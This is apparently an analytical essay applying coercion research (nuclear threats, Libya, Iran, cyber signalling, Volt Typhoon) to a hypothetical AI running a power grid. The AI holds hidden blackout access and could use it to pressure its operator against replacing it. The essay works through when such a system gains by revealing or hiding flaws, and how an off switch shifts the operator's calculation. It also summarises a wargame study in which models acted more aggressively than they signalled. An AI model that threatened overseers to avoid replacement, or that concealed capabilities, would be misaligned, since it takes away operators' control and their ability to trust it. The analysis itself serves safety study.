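Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. Downes and Glaser review both sides in *Compelling with the Bomb?*. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that states with nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail in crises against states without them, and that this advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had them. Matthew Kroenig found that in crises between nuclear states, the side with more weapons usually did better. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that compellent threats by nuclear states work no better than those by other states.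 They argue that a threat to use the bomb is hard to believe because the state making it rarely has enough at stake, usually has conventional forces that could do the job, and would face an enormous international backlash.

Downes and Glaser object that these statistical studies mostly test the effect of owning nuclear weapons, not of threatening to use them. Of the 50 threats by nuclear states that Sechser and Fuhrmann studied, only six involved a nuclear threat of any kind. The share was about 6% in Beardsley and Asal's data and 17% in Kroenig's. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge this, and say their statistics test the popular belief that nuclear weapons matter in every dispute. Downes and Glaser searched for cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten such threats since 1945, in nine crises, and judge that three succeeded: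 the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

The 30% success rate comes from only ten cases, so it is sensitive to how each one is classified. Sechser counts the Soviet threat to France over the Suez Canal in 1956 as a success because France withdrew its forces. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because France very probably withdrew for other reasons. Counting it as a success would raise the rate to 40%.

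They explain the mixed results by whether the target expected the threat. In most crises it did. A government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons and stays in the dispute anyway is likely to care a great deal about the outcome, so the size of the opponent's arsenal no longer predicts who will give way. The outcome then depends on what each side learns during the crisis about how much the other cares. But when a nuclear threat is unexpected, the target hasn't yet allowed for it, and a challenger with a large advantage should be more likely to succeed. Their example is Japan in 1945, although the United States had just used the weapon and was threatening to use more.

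The distinction carries over to the grid case. If the operator already knew that the system could black out the region and decided to replace it anyway, it would learn very little from seeing the capability again. If the operator first learns of the access from the report, it made its plans without allowing for the danger and may well change them. On this reasoning, a hidden capability is most useful for coercion when it is first revealed. An operator can remove some of that advantage by looking for such capabilities before it decides on a replacement.

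Two cases from 1969 show how much a display of force depends on a clear demand. In October, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to make peace. He wanted Moscow but not the American public to notice the alert, so it was limited enough to look like a bluff. Soviet leaders also had to guess what it was for, and the alert failed. Earlier that year, the Soviet Union wanted China to return to talks about their disputed border. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, without success. In August, Soviet officials asked other countries how they would react to a nuclear strike on those facilities, and Downes and Glaser judge that this more explicit threat worked.

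Downes and Glaser doubt that nuclear weapons have won concessions from governments that gave way before anyone threatened them. They argue that a target has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come and the target can usually still concede if it does. They also know of no case in which a government conceded on an important issue this way. But their argument assumes that the target can concede in time. An engineer who thinks a provoked AI system might act within seconds, without warning, has less reason to wait for a threat.

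### Libya gives up its weapons programme

Statistics like these cannot show what the targets believed. Pauly uses documents, memoirs and interviews to study four countries under pressure to give up nuclear weapons programmes, and looks for moments when the assurance changed while the threat stayed the same or grew. American governments tend to neglect assurances. In the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, Pauly counted on average thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances.

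In the 1990s Libya was under sanctions for the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and for its weapons programmes. In 1998 the United States and Britain tied each dispute to its own sanctions, as Pauly recommends. United Nations sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects for trial, and American sanctions would remain until it dealt with the weapons. Libya gave up the suspects in April 1999, and the United Nations suspended its sanctions. The United States also stopped demanding the removal of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

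Gaddafi became more frightened of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and asked other Arab leaders to help convince Washington that Libya opposed terrorism. But Libya also expanded its nuclear programme. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with ten thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A more believable threat had given Gaddafi more reason to keep the programme as insurance, because nobody had convinced him he would be safe without it.

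Secret talks on the weapons began in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact and other guarantees, but were told they would have to disarm first. Gaddafi suspected that this was a trap, and that admitting to a weapons programme would give his enemies a reason to attack him.

In October American and British intelligence services intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two intelligence officers flew to Libya and showed the evidence to Gaddafi's intelligence chief in private, though some officials in Washington would have liked to announce the interception publicly. Within two weeks Libya had let in a team of inspectors. In November the same negotiators produced a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's nuclear programme, and at the next inspection the Libyans handed over designs for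 a warhead. Pauly argues that the disclosures helped because Gaddafi could see from them that a confession would tell the other side little it didn't already know. Gaddafi's son later said that the discreet handling of the ship had reassured his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

On 13 December American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, the overthrown leader of Iraq. Gaddafi still hesitated, although the capture should have hurried the agreement along if fear were enough. He asked again for assurances, which the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave him in a half-hour telephone call. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons.

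For some years the United States and Britain kept their side of the 2003 bargain. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations, and Britain and Libya promised in a 2006 letter not to use force against each other. In 2011 a civil war broke out in Libya, and the United States and Britain joined an air campaign that helped to overthrow Gaddafi. Pauly concludes from the participants' memoirs that the 2003 bargain played no part in the American decision. Officials were worried about a massacre, and only a few junior staff mentioned what countries like Iran might learn from the intervention.

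The American assurance to Libya in 2003 could have been sincere and still failed in 2011, when a different president faced a different emergency. Retraining can similarly change an AI system's aims.

### Iran and the value of a guarantee

Iran's first major concession counts against Pauly's theory, as Pauly acknowledges. In 2003, with American troops in both Iraq and Afghanistan, Iran suspended uranium enrichment and halted its organised warhead programme. The United States had given Iran no assurance, and had not even answered a letter in which Iran reportedly offered to negotiate and asked the Americans not to interfere with its political system. A sufficiently frightening threat can evidently produce a concession without an assurance, though Iran's concession was partial because it continued some weapons research in secret or under civilian cover.

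The next rounds of pressure achieved less. France, Germany and Britain negotiated with Iran from 2003 to 2005, but the United States, which could punish Iran whatever the Europeans agreed, did not take part. Iran resumed enriching uranium.

Pressure on Iran increased sharply from 2010. New sanctions, including a European oil embargo, cut its crude oil exports by half between 2011 and 2013. The United States also moved aircraft into the region. Jake Sullivan, who took part in the negotiations, told Pauly that it did so conspicuously, so that Iran could see it was able to strike. The United States was improving a bomb that could reach Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, under a mountain. The bomb threatened Iran, but the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said it was also meant to reassure Israel and hold it back, since Israel had no weapon that could do the same job.

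Iran wanted to know whether the sanctions would really end. The United States had imposed them over nuclear work, missiles, terrorism and human rights, and could easily have kept a nuclear sanction in place by citing a different reason for it. The negotiators therefore listed in annexes who would get relief and from which sanctions, and the agreement ruled out bringing back the same sanctions for another reason. The White House also agreed with Congress that only a two-thirds majority in both chambers could block the deal. American officials visited Israel so often that an Israeli air strike would have embarrassed whichever official was there at the time. The negotiators did not insist on a full confession about Iran's past weapons research, much of which they already knew about.

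In July 2015 Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and accept intrusive inspections. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and reimposed the sanctions that it had lifted. They soon hurt Iran more than they had before the agreement. Iran's oil exports fell below half a million barrels a day by 2020, compared with a low of just over a million under the earlier sanctions. This time Iran made no concessions. It restarted enrichment at Fordow and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, although the agreement had limited enrichment to less than 4%.

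Pauly treats the two periods almost as a natural experiment, in which the pain increased, the assurance disappeared and the target stopped complying. The comparison is imperfect because the demands also grew. The Trump administration made twelve, covering missiles and Iran's regional policy as well as nuclear work, and Iran might have refused these even if it had fully trusted the Americans. The talks of 2021 are better evidence. By the sixth round the two sides had settled most of the technical questions, and Iran was holding out for a guarantee that no future president would withdraw again, which a senior American official called "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

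The election of a more moderate Iranian president in 2013 and American willingness to let Iran keep some enrichment also helped produce the 2015 agreement. Pauly replies that the secret talks had begun the year before the election, and that Iran had turned down an offer allowing enrichment in 2006. The evidence about Iranian motives is mostly second-hand. Much of it comes from American negotiators, who had a deal to defend and were reporting what they thought the Iranians believed.

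### Testing threat and assurance separately

In a real crisis, power, reputation and the size of the demand change together. The survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues varied power and reputation at random. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 American adults, chosen to represent the country, to imagine advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to a group of uninhabited islands that Japan administers. If the United States refuses, China will harass American patrols to push them out of nearby waters. If it agrees, China "looks forward to peaceful relations".

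Half the respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and the other half read that the United States did. They also read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another island chain. In one version China had kept to the deal since, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam to reopen it. Respondents then said how the United States should answer China's demand, on a four-point scale from accepting it to rejecting it at almost any cost. On five-point scales, they rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces later even if the United States gave in.

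The table gives the average effect of each change. The figures come from Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*.

| Change in the scenario | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.397 | −0.181 | −0.184 |
| China kept its earlier deal | −0.005 | +0.340 | −0.287 |

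Power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, as the theory predicts. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable and had no detectable effect on the threat. Respondents who read that China had kept its deal were about 13% less willing to resist, with their other characteristics held at the average.

More power still made people more willing to comply overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues point out that this need not always happen. The median respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more convincing. When everyone already believes a threat, more power can add little to it and may still weaken the assurance. This could be why the United States, whose threats are rarely in doubt, has such trouble getting weaker countries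 to do what it wants.

The numbers also fit the rule from an earlier section that a target's willingness to comply depends on the gap between the harm it expects if it refuses and if it complies. Chinese superiority widened that gap by 0.397 − 0.181, or about 0.22 points, and the record of restraint widened it by about 0.34. By this rule, Chinese superiority should have had about 64% as much effect on resistance as restraint did, and the actual figure was also 64% (0.184 against 0.287). The match is this close partly by luck, since each estimate has a sizeable margin of error and a point may not mean the same on each scale. But the two figures are still similar after controlling for other characteristics of the respondents, at 84% and 80%.

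The effect of power on assurance is the weakest of the experiment's main results. It explains less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. Under a strict correction for multiple tests, it narrowly misses statistical significance in the simplest analysis but reaches it once the other characteristics are included. The effect of restraint is more robust. Among the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a degree, whom Cebul and colleagues used as a rough stand-in for policymakers, restraint reduced resistance about one and a half times as much as in the full sample, while the effect of power on resistance was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

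The wording probably contributed to the result on restraint. People who read about the broken deal also read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied with a compromise, which nearly answers the question about assurance. Those who read about the kept deal read that Vietnam was grateful. The experiment also measures what members of the public say about an imaginary crisis in which they have nothing to lose.

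Even so, the finding about restraint is uncomfortable for overseers, because people naturally take a record of kept bargains as a reason to relax. In this experiment, such a record made people more willing to give in to a threat, without making the threat less credible. A coercer with a reputation for restraint can therefore get more from the same threat.

### What is different about an AI system

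The experiment compared China's good record only with a bad one. An AI system new to its operator would have neither, and the results don't show how people would judge it. A good record would be worth the full 0.340 points to the system if people treat an unknown party like one that breaks its deals, and about half that if they place it halfway between the good and bad records. States that threaten each other have usually dealt with each other for decades, and even Gaddafi could judge the Americans' promise on weapons partly by what had happened after he handed over the Lockerbie suspects.

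Territory, which was at issue in 123 of the 210 threats that Sechser collected, also matters less to an AI system. A country that has given up a province can at least see whether the other army stops at the new border, but an operator that has given up some permissions may not be able to tell whether the system is using only those. On the other hand, a state whose threat fails can often seize the land anyway, while a grid system cannot take a contract renewal by force, because somebody has to sign it.

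The biggest difference is that the target may control the AI's off switch. In 85% of the pairings in Sechser's data, the target was a minor power, which could resist its challenger but could seldom disarm it. The grid operator might be able to disarm the AI. In the earlier example, a blackout is a loss of 100, keeping the old system is a loss of 30, and the chance of a blackout is 0.6 if the operator refuses and 0.1 if it complies. The average loss is 60 from refusing and 40 from complying. Now suppose the operator can also switch the system off at once and run the grid by hand until the replacement is ready, for a loss of 20. If the attempt has a 5% chance of causing the blackout, the average loss is 25, and switching off is easily the best choice. If the chance is 30%, the average loss is 50, and the operator does better to comply.

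The break-even point is a 20% chance that the off switch fails. But suppose the system has an excellent record of restraint, and the operator is sure that the system will do no harm if it keeps its contract. The operator then loses only 30 by complying, and the break-even point falls to 10%. If the off switch fails 15% of the time, the operator would try to switch off a system it distrusted but give in to one it trusted to keep a bargain.

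## Cyber operations used as signals

The grid system's only weapon is a set of commands sent over a network, so its report is more like proof that a state has broken into a rival's computers than like troops massed at a border. States have found it hard to coerce rivals by displaying cyber force. A state can parade a missile through its capital and still launch it the next day, but if it proves that it can open a rival's floodgates by computer, the rival may soon disconnect them.

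### Why cyber force is hard to display

The floodgates example comes from *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016), which describes the standard objection to cyber threats. A coercer wants the target to know how much it will suffer, but a specific threat shows the target what to repair. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls weapons with this weakness "clandestine capabilities". A new tank still works once the enemy knows about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may not.

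Such a weapon deters nobody if its owner keeps it secret. If the owner claims to have it but offers no proof, the rival will probably not believe the claim. Proving the claim risks losing the weapon and may also expose more than the flaw it exploits. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, by Miguel Alberto Gomez, discusses Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers needed a spy network to carry it to machines with no internet connection, and discovery of the software would have alerted Iran to the network.

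Gomez adds that cyber operations "do not come with a return address". If a target doesn't know who broke in, it can't tell what the intruder wants it to do. The grid system identified itself in its report, but if the engineers had found only an unexplained login, they would have had to consider an outside hacker, a careless colleague and perhaps a rival supplier trying to make the system look dangerous.

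Spying also looks like preparation for an attack, because both require access to the same machines and use similar tools. This makes coercive assurance harder. Suppose a target gives in and later finds the coercer's software on its network. The coercer may only be spying, as states routinely do, but the target could reasonably conclude that more threats are coming. Valeriano and Jensen (2019) warn in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* that the more aggressively states operate in each other's networks, the more they will treat every intrusion as the start of an attack. An AI running a power grid has to probe its own network constantly to find faults, and the probing alone would not show whether it was also looking for ways to cause them.

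### When states reveal secret capabilities

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states sometimes have reason to reveal clandestine capabilities, though most scholars have thought they have little reason to do so. In their account, this depends mainly on whether the state has other ways to do the same thing (uniqueness) and how well the adversary could counter the capability once it knew about it (responsiveness).

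| | Adversary could counter it easily | Adversary would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on how long a repair would take |
| Owner has substitutes | Depends on how much the loss would matter | Reveal |

An example of the top left cell is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military communications, including those used to control nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because it could have been enormously valuable in a war and the Soviets could probably have fixed the flaws it relied on fairly easily.

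The bottom right cell includes a case from 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

The United States first hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, then later advertised it. Austin Long discussed this in International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s, the United States could track these submarines and had few other sources of such good warning of a major war. It kept the capability secret because it expected the Soviets to fix the problem quickly if they learned of it. A spy ring led by John Walker revealed the capability, and the Soviets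 began keeping their submarines close to home, with longer-range missiles. By the 1980s, the United States had regained some of its ability to find them. It now believed that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines, and its admirals discussed submarine tracking openly in Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

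The submarine case fits the theory well, but it is a single case that Green and Long chose themselves. Long judges the publicity "fairly effective" in shaping the competition. This is hard to verify because the Soviet Union had many other reasons to struggle in the 1980s.

The value of revealing a cyber capability also depends on timing. Long thinks that a state in a major war will simply use what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may gain only a pause, because the adversary can back down, fix every vulnerability it has been shown and return to the dispute in two years. Doing so is most useful in a long peacetime rivalry, when the state can turn it into a lasting gain. By this reasoning, the week before a contract decision is a poor time for a coercive display. The operator could grant a short extension, close the access and then replace the system. The system would make a lasting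 gain only if the delay changed something hard to reverse.

A state can sometimes avoid the trade-off by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests doing something similar with anti-ship missiles by showing that they can hit a ship from a certain distance but keeping the technical data secret. Holmes also repeats the strategist Edward Luttwak's warning that appearances mislead. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while the technically superior American ships kept their missiles hidden in the hull. The grid report's simulated blackout could likewise be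 alarming but inaccurate.

### An AI that finds weaknesses faster than people repair them

Green and Long's examples come from a time when clandestine capabilities took years to build. AI systems may make some of these capabilities abundant. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using one of its models had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that, days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had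 reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

A system that finds new weaknesses faster than engineers repair them can easily replace any one of them, and its adversary is slow to respond. This puts it in the cell of the table where revealing a weakness sacrifices little. But one repair may close many routes at once, as a made-up example shows.

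Suppose the grid system has found 20 routes to the switching commands and finds four more each month than the engineers close. It then discloses one. If the engineers fix only that flaw, and each of the other 19 routes has a 10% chance of depending on it, the system loses about three routes and replaces them in about three weeks. If the engineers instead disconnect the system from most of the control network, and each of the other routes has a 90% chance of closing, the system loses about 18 routes and needs about four and a half months to replace them, if it can still search.

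An operator that repairs flaws one at a time is therefore in a weak position against such a system, however hard its engineers work. It can respond much more effectively if it can withdraw whole categories of access. It could also have a different AI system find and fix the same flaws first, or switch off the system that is finding them. An AI system that knows of many unrepaired flaws might therefore still do better to hide them, based on the calculation set out earlier.

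### How often cyber coercion has worked

Gomez writes that states increasingly use cyber operations to coerce, and that less than 5% of these operations have achieved their objectives. The figure needs checking because it seems to mean that cyber threats almost never work. Gomez's note cites three works, including a 2014 article by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness that introduced the first version of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a collection of publicly known cyber operations between rival states.

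Later versions of the dataset give similar percentages. In *Cyber Strategy*, Valeriano, Jensen and Maness found that 5.7% of 192 episodes led to an observable concession (reviewed by Newsome, 2018). Valeriano and Jensen later counted 11 concessions, including temporary ones, in 272 operations. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* compares two versions of the dataset, with 266 and 433 incidents. In the table, "about" marks numbers calculated from the published percentages.

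| Count | Operations | Share with a concession | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 book | 192 | 5.7% | about 11 |
| 2019 policy paper | 272 | 4.0% | 11 |
| Dataset version 1.5 | 266 | 4.5% | about 12 |
| Dataset version 2.0 | 433 | 2.8% | about 12 |

The success rate has halved while the number of concessions has hardly changed, because the researchers have mostly added operations that led to no concession. Many of those operations were never meant to produce one. Espionage makes up 61% of the newest version of the dataset. A spy who steals aircraft plans undetected has succeeded completely, but the theft is counted as an operation without a concession. Newsome makes this objection to the book, pointing out that the book itself says states usually aren't trying to compel anyone.

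Concessions therefore followed fewer than 5% of recorded cyber operations in most versions of the count. The success rate for attempts at coercion is unknown, because nobody separated them from the other operations, and it could be much higher. Of the 272 operations, the 35 that aimed to damage or destroy part of the target's networks were the most likely to involve coercion. If all 11 concessions had come from those 35, their success rate would be 31%. The actual rate is probably lower, since Valeriano and Jensen link most of the concessions to long American campaigns against Chinese and Russian spying. Even 31% would be below the 41.4% that Sechser found for explicit military threats, but Sechser's figure covers only cases with a stated demand.

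The dataset has only 11 or 12 successes, so judgements about single cases matter. In 2014 hackers damaged the network of Sony Pictures and demanded that it not release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Cinemas dropped the film, and Sony eventually released it as a download. The book counts this as a failure because North Korea did not get the outcome it wanted, though Newsome notes that the distributors gave in. The dataset could also miss concessions that a government made privately and explained differently.

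Other evidence supports the sceptics more directly. All 11 concessions in Valeriano and Jensen's count also involved diplomacy, sanctions or military threats, so the cyber operation may have contributed little. They say that cyber operations rarely work alone, and that those that do usually need very sophisticated capabilities, which are costly and risky for the attacker. They cite Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's 2017 article "The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace" as consistent with this. An AI system that could build such capabilities cheaply would still have to make the target believe both the threat and the assurance.

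War on the Rocks' *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* lists more of the sceptics' reasons, including that cyber operations do limited damage and can't easily produce a particular effect at a particular moment. But it objects that people often discuss cyber coercion without comparing it to coercion in general. Most military threats fail too, so a low success rate would not make cyber threats unusual. The limits on damage and timing may also matter less for an AI system that already runs the grid, because it would know the network far better than a foreign hacker could.

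### Giving up one weakness to prove there are more

Neuman and Poznansky think a state with many cyber weapons can coerce another state by revealing one of them, even though the target can then repair the flaw it exploits. The state sends the target's leaders a private message with its demand and the details of a flaw they did not know about, perhaps including the location of the faulty code. The target then has reason to fear other flaws it hasn't been told about. Giving up a weapon that took months to prepare also shows resolve, and the state can show how much it cares about the dispute by choosing a more or less damaging flaw to reveal. Because the message is private, the target can give in without public embarrassment.

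They admit that revealing one flaw may lead the target to others, that the target may misread the message, and that cyber damage may be too small to support a large demand. As they put it, the United States would not give up Hawaii to prevent a blackout. The target also cannot see which weapons the coercer has left. They argue that it can be reasonably sure the remaining weapons are at least as damaging, but a bluffer might reveal its best weapon, or its only one, if the concession were valuable enough.

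The tactic would also work differently for an AI system that found weaknesses easily. A state that discloses a flaw it spent a year finding shows that the dispute matters to it. An AI system that could find another flaw within a week would lose very little by disclosing one, so the disclosure would be weak evidence of its resolve. Disclosing ten unrelated flaws in ten days would be strong evidence that it could find more, but the operator would still have to judge whether it was willing to use them.

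The grid report resembles Neuman and Poznansky's private message without the demand. They note that a state that reveals a flaw without making a threat may be showing goodwill, but that the disclosure still gives the other side a better idea of what the state can do. A well-meaning system that reported its access would therefore show the operator its power, even if it didn't mean to.

A state can also send a signal by not denying an accusation. Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal make this argument in a 2021 article on why states neither confirm nor deny responsibility for cyber operations. Rivals who suspect the state may think it capable and determined, and the state avoids the escalation risk of an open admission. On this view, uncertainty about who carried out an operation helps the coercer, although it still makes the demand harder to understand.

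### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese state. From mid-2021 it gained access to critical infrastructure on Guam and the American mainland, in sectors including energy, water, transport and communications. Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exposed it in May 2023. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The paper classifies the group's activity as data theft and hijacking, and lists no disruption of services.

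In December 2024 Chinese officials met members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the meeting, which was based on accounts from people familiar with it. The Chinese remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The startled Americans took them to mean that China had carried out the Volt Typhoon attacks in response to American support for Taiwan. They later concluded that the attacks were meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over the island.

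SecurityWeek's headline is stronger than this evidence supports. The public has only a newspaper's account of what unnamed people said about how American officials understood the Chinese officials' words. The Americans were in the room and may have understood correctly. But they already believed China was behind the intrusions, so they may have heard a vague remark as a confession.

The intrusions are much better established than their purpose. The group may have been spying, preparing to cut communications in a war, or trying to frighten the United States in advance. Preparing for war works only when the war comes and works best if nobody knows about it, so it is not coercion. The group's efforts to stay hidden fit spying and war preparation better than a display. But the purpose could have changed after Microsoft and the Five Eyes published the evidence in May 2023. China then had little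 secrecy left to protect, and it could turn the exposure into a threat by hinting in Geneva at a capability that Washington had mostly displayed already.

Green and Long's theory explains why China could have given such a hint with little to lose. The group had access to many networks, so it could do without one, and the United States was slow to remove the hackers. According to SecurityWeek, they spent 300 days inside the American electric grid in 2023. Having little to lose is consistent with intending a threat, but it does not prove that China intended one.

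The United States has mainly responded by exposing intrusions and taking down the equipment behind them. In October 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described an operation that researchers had traced over three years. The operation was therefore already under way when the officials met in Geneva. Volt Typhoon used a rapidly changing set of hijacked devices to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026).

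In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains used by two other hacking platforms, which they attributed to QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's foreign ministry said the accusation lacked evidence. It also accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of preparing to disrupt China's national time service, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. If both governments' accusations are true, each has gained access to the other's infrastructure and held back from causing damage.

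These responses do not show whether the threat, if there was one, worked. It would have been meant to deter the United States from joining a war over Taiwan. That war has not happened, and if the United States stayed out of one, it could give many other reasons for doing so. In September 2026, *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) still argued that the United States needed a strategy to counter China's leverage in cyberspace.

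Something similar could happen with the grid system. The engineers find the unused access themselves and ask the system about it, and it replies that reliable operation depends on continuity. It has not sent a report or made a demand, and the engineers may never agree on whether it threatened them. If they then ask it to confirm that the power will stay on, a second vague answer would be stronger evidence of a threat than the first.

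### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In their joint statement of 5 December 2026 about the weaknesses in internet cryptography described earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed a dangerous capability that its holders were not using. The two companies had found the weaknesses separately. They kept their methods secret, named no algorithm, and gave no exact dates for the discoveries.

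The disclosure prompted defensive measures before the public knew its source. On 2 December the NSA called for the move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, to speed up immediately. It cited private disclosures from AI companies, and eight large technology companies backed the call, according to Caputo and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up the switch in their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

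This was not coercion, because the companies made no demand and did not suggest that they would exploit the weaknesses if governments ignored them. They warned that others might make the same discovery, and pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also supported a change of standards that would make their discovery useless, whereas a coercer would want the target to stay vulnerable.

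The companies may still have gained from the disclosure. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted governments to see them as responsible. Officials might also become more reluctant to restrict companies that know about such weaknesses, but that would be fearful deference unless the companies encouraged it. The statement is weak evidence about how an AI system would behave, because the models helped find the weaknesses but people decided what to do with them.

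The case does show that an actor can reveal a capability convincingly without giving others the means to copy it. Green and Long expected people to disbelieve a claim made without proof. Here, two competing companies made the same claim, a government agency that had received the details acted on it, and both companies committed to an expensive change in their own systems. This gave the public reason to believe the weaknesses existed without seeing the mathematics. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had described in detail its attacks on HAWK and AES, neither of which affected any system in use.

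When a weakness is slow to repair, a coercer can reveal more about it, because the target will stay vulnerable long after learning of it. For the same reason, an honest discloser should keep the method secret until most people have made the repair. If the repair is quick, the discloser can give the details to the engineers who will make it.

Secrecy made the warning harder to understand. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The NSA's call came two days later and concerned different weaknesses, but outsiders could not easily tell. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

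OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement partly to end the confusion. Johnson (2026) took it as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. An unnamed American official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

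## Experiments and incidents with language models

Researchers have begun to test what language models do when they can make threats, but most of these tests involve explicit threats or open escalation. None of the studies below tests whether a model given a harmful capability shows it to people without using it. A study of simulated nuclear crises comes closest.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

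In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

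In each turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then gave a public signal of what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, conventional attacks and nuclear tests to the destruction of the enemy's capital. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. A nuclear test scored 250, a first tactical nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The difference between the scores of the signalled and chosen actions shows how far a model departed from its stated intention.

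The table leaves out wins in games that models played against themselves. An action counts as matching its signal if the two scores are within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions matching signals | Conditional threats made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 241 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | about 10 |

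Payne finds that Claude was honest at low stakes but deceptive at high stakes. When its actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions scoring between 200 and 500 went further than it had signaled. Some of this pattern would appear even if the mismatches were random, because an unusually aggressive action is more likely to exceed its signal than to fall short of it.

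The design also makes it hard to say who was deceived. Players were told to give a signal and an action separately, which invites them to make the two differ. Payne describes a turn in which neither side saw the other's signal until both had committed to their actions, though another passage treats signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If signals were hidden until then, a false one could not mislead the opponent about the move it described and could only affect how far the opponent trusted later signals.

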